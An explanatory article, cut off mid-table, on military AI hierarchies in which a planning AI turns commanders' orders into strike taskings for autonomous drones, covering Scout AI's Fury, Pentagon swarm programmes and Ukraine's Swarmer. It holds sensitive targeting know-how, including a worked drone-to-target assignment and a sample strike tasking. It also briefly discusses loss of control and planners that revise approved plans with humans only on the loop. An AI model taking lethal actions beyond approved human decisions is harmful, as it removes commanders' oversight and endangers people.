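# Military AI hierarchies in which a capable planner tasks simple autonomous weapons

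## What does it mean for a capable planner to task simple autonomous weapons?

In a military AI hierarchy, one AI system turns a commander's goal into jobs and assigns them to many machines, some of them armed. This system plans the whole operation, considering where the enemy may come from, which machines are free and what order things must happen in. The machines below it may do little more than fly to a place, recognise one kind of object and hit it. Armies have long divided work between staff officers who plan and units that act. In these hierarchies, software does much of the staff officers' work, and some of the weapons can finish an attack on their own.

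Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, sorted autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms (ships or aircraft that pick their own targets), and planning systems, the top layer of the hierarchy, which plan operations and direct other machines or people to attack. He found no example of a planning system, even in research and development, but companies and armed forces are now building them.

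### The parts of the hierarchy

The planner is the AI system that interprets the commander's goal, divides it into tasks and assigns them. The Pentagon and its suppliers often call such software an orchestrator. An effector is a device that carries out a task in the physical world. The term has long been used in AI. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much independence developers should give AI software, quotes the standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In a military hierarchy, the effector is typically a weapon, such as a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes. A tasking is the message that gives an effector its objective, area, time limit and constraints.

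Command and control (C2) refers to the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. In a glossary that American experts wrote for a dialogue with Chinese counterparts, the Brookings Institution (2024) defines command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. People or systems that exercise control often do so on a commander's behalf, without holding that authority themselves. By these definitions, a planner exercises control without having command, and an officer remains responsible for what it sends out. Control also depends on communication, and an enemy can jam a radio link, which is a large part of the appeal of weapons that can complete a task after losing the link.

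The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) lists find (detect a possible target), fix (establish exactly where it is), track (keep it in view), target (decide what to use against it and obtain approval) and engage (attack). A hierarchy divides these steps among several machines. Scouts can find and track targets, the planner can match weapons to them, and the attack drones engage.

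*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. Even a guided missile with a sophisticated seeker is semi-autonomous if it homes in by itself on an aircraft the pilot chose.

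Writers on the subject usually express the same distinction in terms of a loop. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) describes a human as "in the loop" when the machine takes some action and then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human "on the loop", the machine does not wait, but a person watches and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop". These terms describe individual functions better than whole machines, since a drone may navigate with nobody involved and still need a person's consent to strike. They also don't correspond exactly to policy. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out is not the same as requiring a human in the loop.

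### Capability and autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for two distinct properties. Capability is how well a system reasons and over how wide a range of problems, and autonomy is how much it does without human approval. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) treats a machine's complexity, its relationship to a human controller and the type of task as three independent dimensions. It shows why the task matters by comparing a land mine with a toaster. Both work by very simple switches and run with humans out of the loop once someone has set them, but they differ in what the switch does.

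The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is highly autonomous but barely capable. It circles over an area until its sensors detect an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and destroys it. It has been able to do this without further human input since the early 1990s, but it can do almost nothing else. Horowitz notes that a Harpy will hit a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base, but adds that this does not make it unpredictable, because its algorithm is simple.

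A planner can be highly capable and still have little autonomy. It might read intelligence reports, weigh several courses of action and draft a detailed plan for fifty drones, then do nothing until an officer approves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes the civilian equivalent, a capable agent that must consult its user before each action, and contrasts it with software that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised. US commanders use the same distinction to describe their own systems. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, one says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

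Autonomy is partly a setting, so an armed force can change it without modifying the machine. Anduril, an American defence company, sells a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other Altius drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement, which puts a human in the loop. The drone's capability is the same in both descriptions. A reviewer who records how a system runs today therefore learns little about how it could run next month.

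The two properties do affect each other in practice. Armed forces limit autonomy partly because the machines are not yet good enough, as Just Security also observes, so better machines remove one reason for restraint. Speed also encourages autonomy. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that commanders may come to see the human as a bottleneck as the tempo of AI-enabled combat rises. The properties are still independent in principle, which is enough to rule out the inference that a weapon acting alone must be intelligent, or that a system which only advises must be harmless.

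"Simple" is also a matter of degree. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones of the kind flying in Ukraine, where a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, may judge whether an object is a target while heavier computing happens in a distant data centre. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, needs a person to pick the target and can then carry out the rest of the attack. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator in an emergency, and its makers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage, depending on the frame rate, which they consider little training data for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside.

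Other machines are harder to call simple because they do some of the planner's work. Wood and colleagues use "full mission autonomy" for a weapon that receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack, and they count several uncrewed combat aircraft now in development as steps towards it. Some ground vehicles, including those of the US company Scout AI, already carry sizeable models of their own.

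### An example: the bridge

A commander orders the planner to keep armoured vehicles from crossing the bridge between 02:00 and 05:00 and to spare civilian traffic. The planner has ten scout drones, which carry cameras but no weapons, and forty one-way attack drones.

Some of the planning is arithmetic. If a scout can stay up for 45 minutes and each of the bridge's two approach roads needs one scout overhead, three hours of cover takes four flights per road. That requires eight scouts if there is no time to recharge them, which leaves two to replace losses. If the planner sends two attack drones at each vehicle in case one misses, forty drones are enough for twenty vehicles. If twenty-five vehicles arrive, it could send two drones at fifteen of them and one at each of the other ten.

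The planner could instead wait until the lead vehicle is on the bridge and wreck it there to block the rest. This would use fewer drones, but it would also trap any civilian car behind the wreck. In the order, "spare" could mean only that nobody attacks civilian traffic, or also that the traffic can keep moving. Unless an officer notices the ambiguity, the planner chooses which meaning to follow.

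At 02:50 a scout's camera picks up six vehicles on the eastern road. The planner tasks each of twelve attack drones to fly there and strike a tracked armoured vehicle inside a marked 800-metre stretch before 03:10, or otherwise turn away and land. Each drone compares its camera images with a stored description, picks a match and dives. The planner's message doesn't include the bridge or the commander's purpose, because the drone can carry out the strike without that information.

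| Decision | Falls to |
|---|---|
| Whether to use force at the bridge, during which hours, against which kind of vehicle | The commander |
| What "armoured", "stopped" and "spared" mean where the order leaves room | The planner, unless a person checks |
| Which roads the scouts watch, when attack drones launch, how many go to each vehicle | The planner |
| Whether a plan or a particular strike goes ahead | A person, if there is one in the loop; otherwise the planner |
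| Whether the object in view matches the tasking | The attack drone |
| The flight path, the final dive, turning away when the time runs out | The attack drone |

The fourth row can change overnight without any change to the drones or the planner. An officer might approve every strike, approve the whole plan at 01:30 and then watch a screen with a recall button, or approve the plan and go to sleep.

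How the targets are selected also affects whether the drones count as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Under the US directive, a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group that an operator has selected. Drones sent to attack "armoured vehicles on the eastern road" that choose among whatever they find are therefore autonomous weapons. If an operator looks at the scout's pictures and selects that particular column of six, and the drones engage only those vehicles, they are semi-autonomous. They would not be semi-autonomous if the planner selected the column instead, because the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person, although lawyers and officials dispute how such definitions apply to newer systems.

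### Why a review of the parts can miss the whole

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals in ways their makers did not foresee or want. The Brookings Institution glossary describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because its goals diverge from theirs or because it can deceive them or copy itself. The attack drone at the bridge poses no such risk, because it only recognises tracked vehicles and dives at them. The planner does reason about goals, but it only produces messages and never fires a weapon itself.

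So each half of the hierarchy has an accurate and reassuring description. But suppose the planner marks the wrong 800 metres, a stretch of the western road where the commander's own armoured vehicles are withdrawing. Twelve drones fly there and strike tracked armoured vehicles inside the marked area before the deadline. The drones would pass a test of whether they hit what the tasking describes, where and when it allows. A reviewer who looked only at the planner could have classed it as office software that writes plans. The crews die because the planner marked the wrong area and the drones attacked the vehicles there.

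Existing categories encourage people to consider the planner and the weapons separately. The US directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. That wording excludes the scouts and arguably the planner, though the US military's definition of a weapon system includes "all related equipment", which could be read to cover the planner. Wood and colleagues similarly treat AI that supports decisions and AI in weapons as separate classes. The concern with decision support is that people will hand over moral judgment or defer too readily to the machine, while the concern with weapons that have only limited autonomy is mostly whether they hit the right target. Wood and colleagues are right that a criticism of one kind of system may not apply to another. In a hierarchy, however, the weapon acts on the planner's output, so even a perfectly reliable drone will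 carry out the planner's mistakes.

Horowitz was fairly relaxed about autonomous munitions because a person still launches them. He argued that this person decides, presumably on sufficient information, that firing is necessary, so the munition is morally not far from a bullet. That argument holds only if a person really makes the launch decision. If the planner makes it, the argument no longer applies, even though the drone is the same. Of his three types of autonomous system, Horowitz thought planning systems were the hardest to predict and the most directly linked to fears of existential risk.

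In the bridge example, the planner has no effectors and so can do no damage directly, and forty small drones whose taskings expire after twenty minutes can do only limited damage, whatever their instructions. These limits are less reassuring when a planner can task thousands of machines of different kinds across a whole front. According to Just Security, autonomy may in future lie mainly in a mesh of connected platforms, with the individual weapon as one part of it.

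## Who is building such systems, and what have they shown?

In 2016, Horowitz found no planning systems. Since then, an American start-up has demonstrated one on a test site, the Pentagon has offered $100 million for others, and Ukrainian units have flown small groups of drones that divide an attack among themselves. The software in these projects does very different amounts of planning, which the word "swarm" tends to obscure. *Drone Swarms* (2026), a post on the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, calls it one of the most overused words of the war, because people apply it even to large Russian Shahed drone attacks. A hundred drones can arrive together without a planner if somebody programmed each route beforehand.

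### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, has given the fullest public demonstration of a hierarchy. In February 2026 it showed software called Fury Orchestrator directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. TechSpot, drawing partly on the magazine Wired, describes the sequence:

1. Someone typed a short order into Fury Orchestrator.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training) planned the mission and divided it up.
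3. The large model delegated the parts to models of about 10 billion parameters, which ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that steers and flies each machine.
4. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which flew towards an unarmed truck.
5. The software cleared one drone to detonate its explosive charge on impact, and the drone destroyed the truck.

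According to TechSpot, no human intervened in real time. Scout AI (2026) says in its press release that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before executing it, and that an operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". Both accounts can be true, because a person can approve a plan at the start and then let the software carry it through to the explosion. That person is then on the loop rather than in it during the strike itself.

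Scout AI also says that once a drone had identified the truck, Fury changed the plan, redirecting the other machines and working out the next actions by itself. The commander had therefore approved a plan that the software could revise.

The drones in this demonstration are also less simple than those in the bridge example. A 10-billion-parameter model is far larger than the small vision models that run on a hobbyist computer, and TechSpot describes each machine as an independent agent that issues its own commands. Fury has a capable planner above fairly capable subordinates, with narrow flight and driving software below them.

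Most of this detail comes from the company, which filmed the event and says it used no script, computer-generated imagery or manual control. Even if that account is accurate, one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half its missions would still have a 50% chance of passing a single trial. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 missions, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row under realistic conditions. The company also set out the truck as a target, so the strike is weak evidence that Fury can tell a military truck from a civilian one. Horowitz, who has since worked at the Pentagon, told reporters that the United States needs such experiments to stay competitive, but that verifying these models' reliability and security is hard.

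Scout AI expected Fury to need at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy. The company held four Pentagon contracts at the time and has since raised $100 million. OODA Loop, citing TechCrunch, which visited the company's training site on a military base, reports that Scout AI plans to use Fury for logistics first and for autonomous weapons soon afterwards.

### The Orchestrator challenge

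The Pentagon wants software of this kind from several suppliers. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in launching a prize challenge worth up to $100 million. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the product as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by autonomous vehicles of any make. Companies had until 25 January to apply. Those selected go through a series of sprints on increasingly hard parts of the problem, and any company that fails a sprint drops out.

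Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the DAWG's director, said he wanted people to command machines in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. He added that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. The second demand may be harder to meet than the first, because an operator can easily follow one drone on a map but has far more to understand when a planner keeps reassigning a mixed fleet. The launch announcement included no test of whether operators understand what the system is doing.

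The challenge follows a disappointing attempt to buy the drones themselves. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes the DAWG as essentially a new name for Replicator, a programme that set out to buy thousands of small autonomous drones and missed its August 2025 delivery goal. More drones would not have been enough, since commanders cannot spare a soldier to fly each one. The article also describes the Navy's earlier swarm trials as modest. One used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another had drones follow choreographed movements.

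Much of what is known about the entrants comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. OpenAI joined as a partner of two companies that the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets. Translation is harder to separate from planning when the spoken order leaves more open. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models.

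Google advanced in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but told the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, that it would not continue. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. This suggests that ethical objections played a part, though it doesn't establish that they were decisive.

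On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the department's description of software that lets one operator direct different unmanned vehicles across several domains, such as air and sea. The department tied this directly to using "low-cost consumable drones in mass", which matches the model of a capable planner directing cheap weapons. It will publish the results only when the challenge is complete, so ten months after the launch outsiders had no official figures for how many machines one operator could handle or how often the software misread an order.

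### Swarm Forge and the Florida strike

Through its Swarm Forge project, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is also asking companies for AI agents that let drones agree on roles among themselves, without an orchestrator, so that losing one machine does not stop the rest. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reports that officials wanted "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm, but also "meaningful human command" over the systems. These two aims are easiest to reconcile if command means setting the task and its limits at the start, and hard to reconcile if it means approving every strike.

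Two other requests in the solicitation would make the drones harder to test. MeriTalk quotes a requirement that they work "in a non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same situation need not produce the same behaviour twice. Officials also wanted "in-field learning", which would adjust the drones' confidence thresholds and the types of object they recognise during a mission. A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which the recognition software reports a match. If testers approve a drone with a 90% threshold for identifying tanks, and the threshold falls to 60% in flight, the drone will find more tanks but also make more mistakes, so the test results will no longer be an accurate measure of its performance.

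The Pentagon planned to test the entries at quarterly events, the first on 22–26 June 2026, with at least four drones flying at once. It hoped to have packages of drones, software and tactics ready for combat units within 90 days. Pentagon officials conceded that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" for massed robots, and according to DefenseScoop, they did not explicitly say how the project would fill the gap in doctrine. A solicitation shows what the Pentagon wants, but not whether any company can supply it.

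Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* links the Swarm Forge project to a live-fire strike in Florida in January 2026. The drone software company Auterion (2026) says that a single operator commanded three autonomous drones with armour-piercing warheads, which destroyed three separate targets at the same time. Auterion says that troops from four services observed the operation, but the Pentagon's research office, in an account carried by Defense and Munitions, says that they "conducted" it. The difference matters because a company engineer who knows the software well may get results that an ordinary soldier would not. A Pentagon video from the same range shows a drone blowing up an inflatable tank. The strike shows that one person can set three armed drones on three targets, but it is weaker evidence about planning, since so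 few drones and targets leave the software little to work out.

### Swarmer in Ukraine

There is combat evidence for simpler software. Swarmer, a company with operations in Ukraine, makes a program that lets a few drones carry out an attack together. Two of the more detailed public accounts, *Drone Swarms Go to War* and The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, summarise the same Wall Street Journal report, so they are not independent evidence.

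In a typical mission, one reconnaissance drone flies ahead of two bombers, each able to carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator marks the zone to search, views targets in the reconnaissance drone's video and orders the strike. The drones then select which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, remaining battery power and munitions. If one drone fails, the others take over its work. The drones keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed, so one human authorisation can cover several bombs.

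The operator can abort, but the system lets them transmit to the drones only once a minute, to limit enemy interference. An order to stop could therefore arrive almost a minute late, and a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers almost a kilometre in that time.

The reported group sizes vary with what people are counting:

- A usual mission involves three drones, or three to eight in The Decoder's account.
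- The largest successful test in these accounts used 25, and Swarmer was preparing one with 100.
- The company designed the software to manage up to 690.

DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025) reports the company's estimate that one operator could control 20 drones or more, though the number is lower in practice. Swarmer's system also cuts the crew for a strike from nine people to three. Ukraine's army is short of soldiers, so this reduction is at least as important to the system's appeal there as the drones are.

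The newest figure, which is much larger, comes from Fink and Westlake (2026), who write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink co-founded the company. Swarmer used the same figure around the time of its stock market listing in 2026 and again in its results that November (Swarmer, 2026), so it is evidently a round minimum. It counts missions that the software supported in some way, not attacks that several drones divided among themselves.

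RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence institute, finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. It prefers to call today's technology "single operator, multi-platform". The Decoder describes routine use of swarms, but the disagreement is partly about the word, which RUSI reserves for groups that react to new situations by themselves. RUSI also gives little weight to the number of vehicles alone. A 2007 study predicted that one controller could never reliably handle more than five vehicles, and one can now handle 100. That increase came from better autopilots, networking and onboard chips, and did not require a machine that understands what a commander wants.

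Fink and Westlake say that in the Ukrainian model the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. They also warn that once drones enter contested airspace and lose communications, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence. Fink has a commercial reason to stress this, because Swarmer partners with an intelligence company, but the warning also applies to the wrongly marked road in the bridge example.

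Ukraine also uses group control for unarmed cargo drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without GPS. The operator then flies each drone manually for the final minutes. The ministry says the Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. In attack drones, by contrast, software often takes over for the last part of the flight.

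### Lattice, a new command and China

Anduril's Lattice addresses the more basic problem that machines from different makers cannot read one another's messages. Sacra's *Scout AI's Fury enables mixed fleets*, a market analysis, lists Lattice's tasking interfaces, "entity models" and tools for connecting other companies' hardware. An entity model is a standard format for describing an object, so a suspected tank seen by one drone has the same description on every screen. Robotics Press' *Drone Swarm Technology* describes Lattice as a command-and-control operating system and reports demonstrations in which it coordinated Anduril's small Ghost drones and Altius attack drones.

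A common interface like this can carry a planner's tasks as easily as a person's, so Lattice could be the connecting layer in a hierarchy whose planner came from elsewhere. Sacra treats Lattice as the closest comparison to Fury, but Fury works differently. It reads each vehicle's documentation and writes commands in the form that vehicle already accepts. Scout AI presents this as a way to run mixed fleets without changing the vehicles' software.

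The Pentagon is also preparing an organisation to use these tools. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would speed up the adoption of robotic systems across the armed forces and combine buying them with operating them. The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the target date is 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon will ask Congress for the necessary legislation. Until then a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command. One of the team's two leaders, the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, also spoke for the Orchestrator programme in the November announcement, so the team already has a link to the software the command would use.

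Drone light shows prove that many drones can fly together without colliding, but people program every movement in advance, so the shows are not evidence of whether China has a planner that can interpret an order. Discussions of China tend to start from an image of drone clouds descending on Taiwan, and RUSI points out that this image sometimes comes from such shows.

### How the systems compare

| System | How capable the planner is | How simple the effectors are | Where a human approves |
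|---|---|---|---|
| Scout AI's Fury | High: a model of over 100 billion parameters plans and revises the mission | Not very simple: the vehicles carry models of about 10 billion parameters | The plan, before it starts; the February strike had no real-time human intervention |
| Orchestrator challenge | High by intention: it must turn plain language into tasks for a mixed fleet | Varied, including cheap expendable drones | No approval point in the launch announcement; the operator must understand what the system is doing |
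| Swarm Forge | Shared among the drones, which assign their own roles | Small drones, but with target recognition that can change in flight | "Meaningful human command" with minimal intervention |
| Auterion's Florida strike | Little shown: three drones against three targets | Simple: one-way strikes | One operator commands all three drones |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Low: it decides which drone attacks and when | Fairly simple: scouts and bombers | The search zone, then each target |
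| Ukraine's cargo groups | Low: it calculates routes | Simple: they carry supplies | The area, with manual control in the final minutes |
| Anduril's Lattice | Depends on who or what writes the tasks | Varied, including Altius attack drones | Depends on how the user sets it up |

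## How does a commander's goal become instructions for each weapon?

A commander states a goal in words, but a drone's autopilot accepts only coordinates, altitudes, times and a short list of commands. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". At the time, a swarm could search an area for red things, but only if a programmer had first defined "red thing". Language models can now supply many such definitions, which is why companies put them at the top of the hierarchy. Most of the steps below them are older and consist of geometry and arithmetic.

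### Interpreting the order

The planner first turns the order into a form that other software can use. *CoordField* (2025) describes a system for city drones in which a language model extracts the location, task type and priority from a vague request. The order about the bridge would yield a place (the bridge and its two approach roads), a task (stop), an object (armoured vehicles), a window (02:00 to 05:00) and a constraint (spare civilian traffic).

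Filling in such a form can hide a guess, because "spare" might or might not mean that civilian traffic must keep moving. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes writing down in advance what the software should do when something is unclear. For example, an agent that rebooks business trips must ask if it doesn't know when the meeting starts. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, and it must refer anything international to a person. A bridge order could similarly require the software to send any plan that closes a road to civilians back to the officer.

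The proposal is conceptual. A rule to ask about unclear words helps only if the model detects that a word is unclear. A model that uses the first meaning it finds will fill in the field without asking.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps that are each permissible can be forbidden in combination. For example, the order may allow a strike on the eastern road and another on the western road, but wrecks on both would close the bridge to everyone.

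### Building the picture and dividing the goal

Next the planner combines the scouts' reports with a map and the positions and battery levels of its own drones. Counting vehicles takes some reasoning because two scouts may report the same ones. If one scout reports six vehicles, and another reports six a minute later and 200 metres nearer the bridge, there could be six or twelve. A column moving at 12 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in a minute, so six is the better guess.

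*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated searches by up to five drones. A language model read one sentence from the operator, used an old aerial map to choose places to inspect, and sent the drones there. A small vision model then checked their camera images for fires, road accidents and oil spills. The swarm located the incident in 244 of 255 missions. Five of the eleven failures happened because the language model put no waypoint near the incident, and six because the vision model missed something a drone had flown over.

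False alarms were much more common than misses. In the wildfire missions, typically only 57% of the images the drones reported showed the fire. That is tolerable when a person reviews the images afterwards, but a planner that treated every report as a target would often attack the wrong thing.

Once the planner has a picture of the situation, it divides the goal into subgoals. At the bridge, the subgoals might be to keep a scout over each road, hold the attack drones ready, identify whatever approaches, stop armoured vehicles short of the bridge, check the result and keep a reserve. The order matters because an attack drone needs a location from a scout before it can take off.

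When the six vehicles appear on the eastern road at 02:50, the planner turns the subgoal of stopping them into a place and time for the attack. Suppose the column is 4 kilometres from the bridge and moving at 12 kilometres an hour. It will reach the bridge at 03:10, so the drones must stop it before then. The attack drones need five to nine minutes to reach the column, so the planner has to send them to where the vehicles will be. It chooses the 800-metre stretch that begins 2.4 kilometres from the bridge. The front of the column should enter this stretch at 02:58 and leave it at 03:02, so the planner times the drones to arrive at 03:00.

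### Assigning drones to targets

Deciding which drone takes which target is a numerical problem that an ordinary algorithm solves better than a language model. A version with two drones shows how it works. The flight times are in minutes:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 |

The obvious rule of assigning the shortest flight first can increase the total flight time. Suppose drone A can reach target 1 in 4 minutes and target 2 in 5, while drone B needs 5 minutes to reach target 1 and 9 to reach target 2. The rule sends A to target 1 and B to target 2, for a total of 13 minutes. Swapping the targets reduces the total to 10 minutes.

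With more drones, the algorithm looks for the pairing that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the flight time from drone $i$ to target $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if drone $i$ gets target $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each drone gets one target and each target gets one drone. Two drones for each of six vehicles makes twelve places to fill, and twelve drones can fill them in about 479 million ways. The computer doesn't have to try them all. The Hungarian algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of drones, so a laptop needs a fraction of a second.

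But minimising total flight time may be the wrong goal. Suppose drone A were 1 minute from target 1 and drone B 8 minutes from target 2, with the other two flights still at 5 minutes. Sending A to target 1 and B to target 2 would give the smaller total, 9 minutes against 10, but the last drone would arrive after 8 minutes instead of 5. If the targets will be gone in 6 minutes, only the pairing with the larger total gets both drones there in time. Sautenkov and colleagues similarly try to keep the longest route short, because their mission ends when the last drone returns. Their software assigns waypoints one at a time, farthest first, each to the drone whose route would be shortest after adding it. This method is quick but doesn't guarantee the best answer.

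These calculations don't take into account what the targets are. If target 2 were a bus, the flight times and the assignment would be the same, and a better optimiser would only get drones to it sooner. Whether a target belongs on the list has to be decided at an earlier step or by a person.

### A sample tasking

The planner now writes a message for each drone. One of the twelve might look like this:

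| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Attack drone 23 |
| Sender | Planner, with a digital signature that the drone can check |
| Approval | Duty officer, whole plan, 01:30 |
| Objective | Strike one tracked armoured vehicle |
| Preferred match | Third vehicle from the western end of the column |
| Area | A strip 800 metres long and 60 metres wide, given as four map coordinates |
| Timing | Launch at 02:55, arrive at 03:00 |
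| Expiry | 03:10 |
| Minimum recognition score | 90% |
| Do not strike if | The camera detects a car, van or bus within 40 metres of the target |
| If nothing matches | Turn away and land at recovery point 2 |
| If the link fails | Continue until expiry |

The preferred match keeps too many drones from attacking the same vehicle. If twelve drones each picked one of the six vehicles at random, any given vehicle would have an 11% chance of not being attacked.

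The area and the expiry time replace a flight path. UNIDIR recounts that the US Air Force requested a flight plan for each drone when it began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from an aircraft. The drones work out their own paths in the air, so planners had to learn to specify a box of airspace instead. The drones are free to react within the box, but planners know less about what they will do there.

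The commander's time window and target type fit into the message, but "spare civilian traffic" is reduced to a rule about vehicles within 40 metres. The message has no field for keeping the road open, if that is what the commander meant. To do that, the planner would have had to choose a different place or method, because six wrecks will block the eastern road just as a wreck on the bridge would.

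Software can check a tasking before it goes out. *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, Iannoli's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, describes a system that rejects a take-off command unless it includes an altitude above zero. Checks like this catch malformed commands, but they don't catch a correctly formatted command with coordinates for the wrong road. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would require human approval before any recommendation affects a weapon. Nobody has built or tested it yet.

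### Monitoring and replanning

At 03:01 the scouts report four vehicles burning and two still moving, 1.8 kilometres from the bridge. Those two will reach it at 03:10. The nearest attack drones need five minutes to get there, so the planner must send new taskings by 03:05. It has 28 attack drones left and sends four to a new stretch closer to the bridge. If an officer must approve the change, they have at most four minutes to review it.

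How often each part of a hierarchy should replan is an old question in robotics. Albus, Huang and colleagues, in *4D/RCS Version 2.0*, set out an answer in 2002 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). 4D/RCS is a reference design for the software of unmanned military vehicles, built as a stack of levels. Each level receives a task from the level above, plans with its own model of the surroundings and hands smaller tasks to the level below. Going up the stack, plans cover a longer time and a wider area in less detail:

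| Level | What it coordinates | How far ahead it plans | How often it replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 hours | At least every 2 hours |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 hours | Every 25 minutes |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 hour | Every 5 minutes |
| Section | Several vehicles | 10 minutes | Every minute |
| Vehicle | Everything on one vehicle | 1 minute | Every 5 seconds |
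| Subsystem | One function, such as avoiding obstacles | 5 seconds | Every half-second |
| Primitive | Groups of motors | Half a second | Every 50 milliseconds |
| Servo | A single motor | 50 milliseconds | Every 5 milliseconds |

In 4D/RCS, fifty drones working for three hours correspond roughly to the company level. A company-level plan changes every 25 minutes, but the column reaches the bridge in 20 minutes. The section level would handle the column minute by minute while the company level managed batteries and reserves. A hierarchy with only a planner and simple weapons lacks these middle levels, so the planner has to work on both timescales at once.

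Simple weapons already handle the lowest levels well. When a gust pushes a drone sideways, its motors correct within milliseconds, and the drone doesn't need to report to the planner. The middle levels are harder, and researchers have neglected them. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller et al., 2024), a research agenda led by the US Army Research Laboratory, observed that work on hierarchical machine learning typically covered only two levels. When people could give the system feedback, it was at only one level.

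### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

In the bridge example the planner writes every tasking itself, but the drones could also settle some of the details among themselves. Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, a report subtitled "The Coming Swarm", distinguished four methods of coordination, which he summarised five months later in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). They run from the most centralised to the least:

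| Method | At the bridge | Communications it needs | What the swarm loses when a machine dies |
|---|---|---|---|
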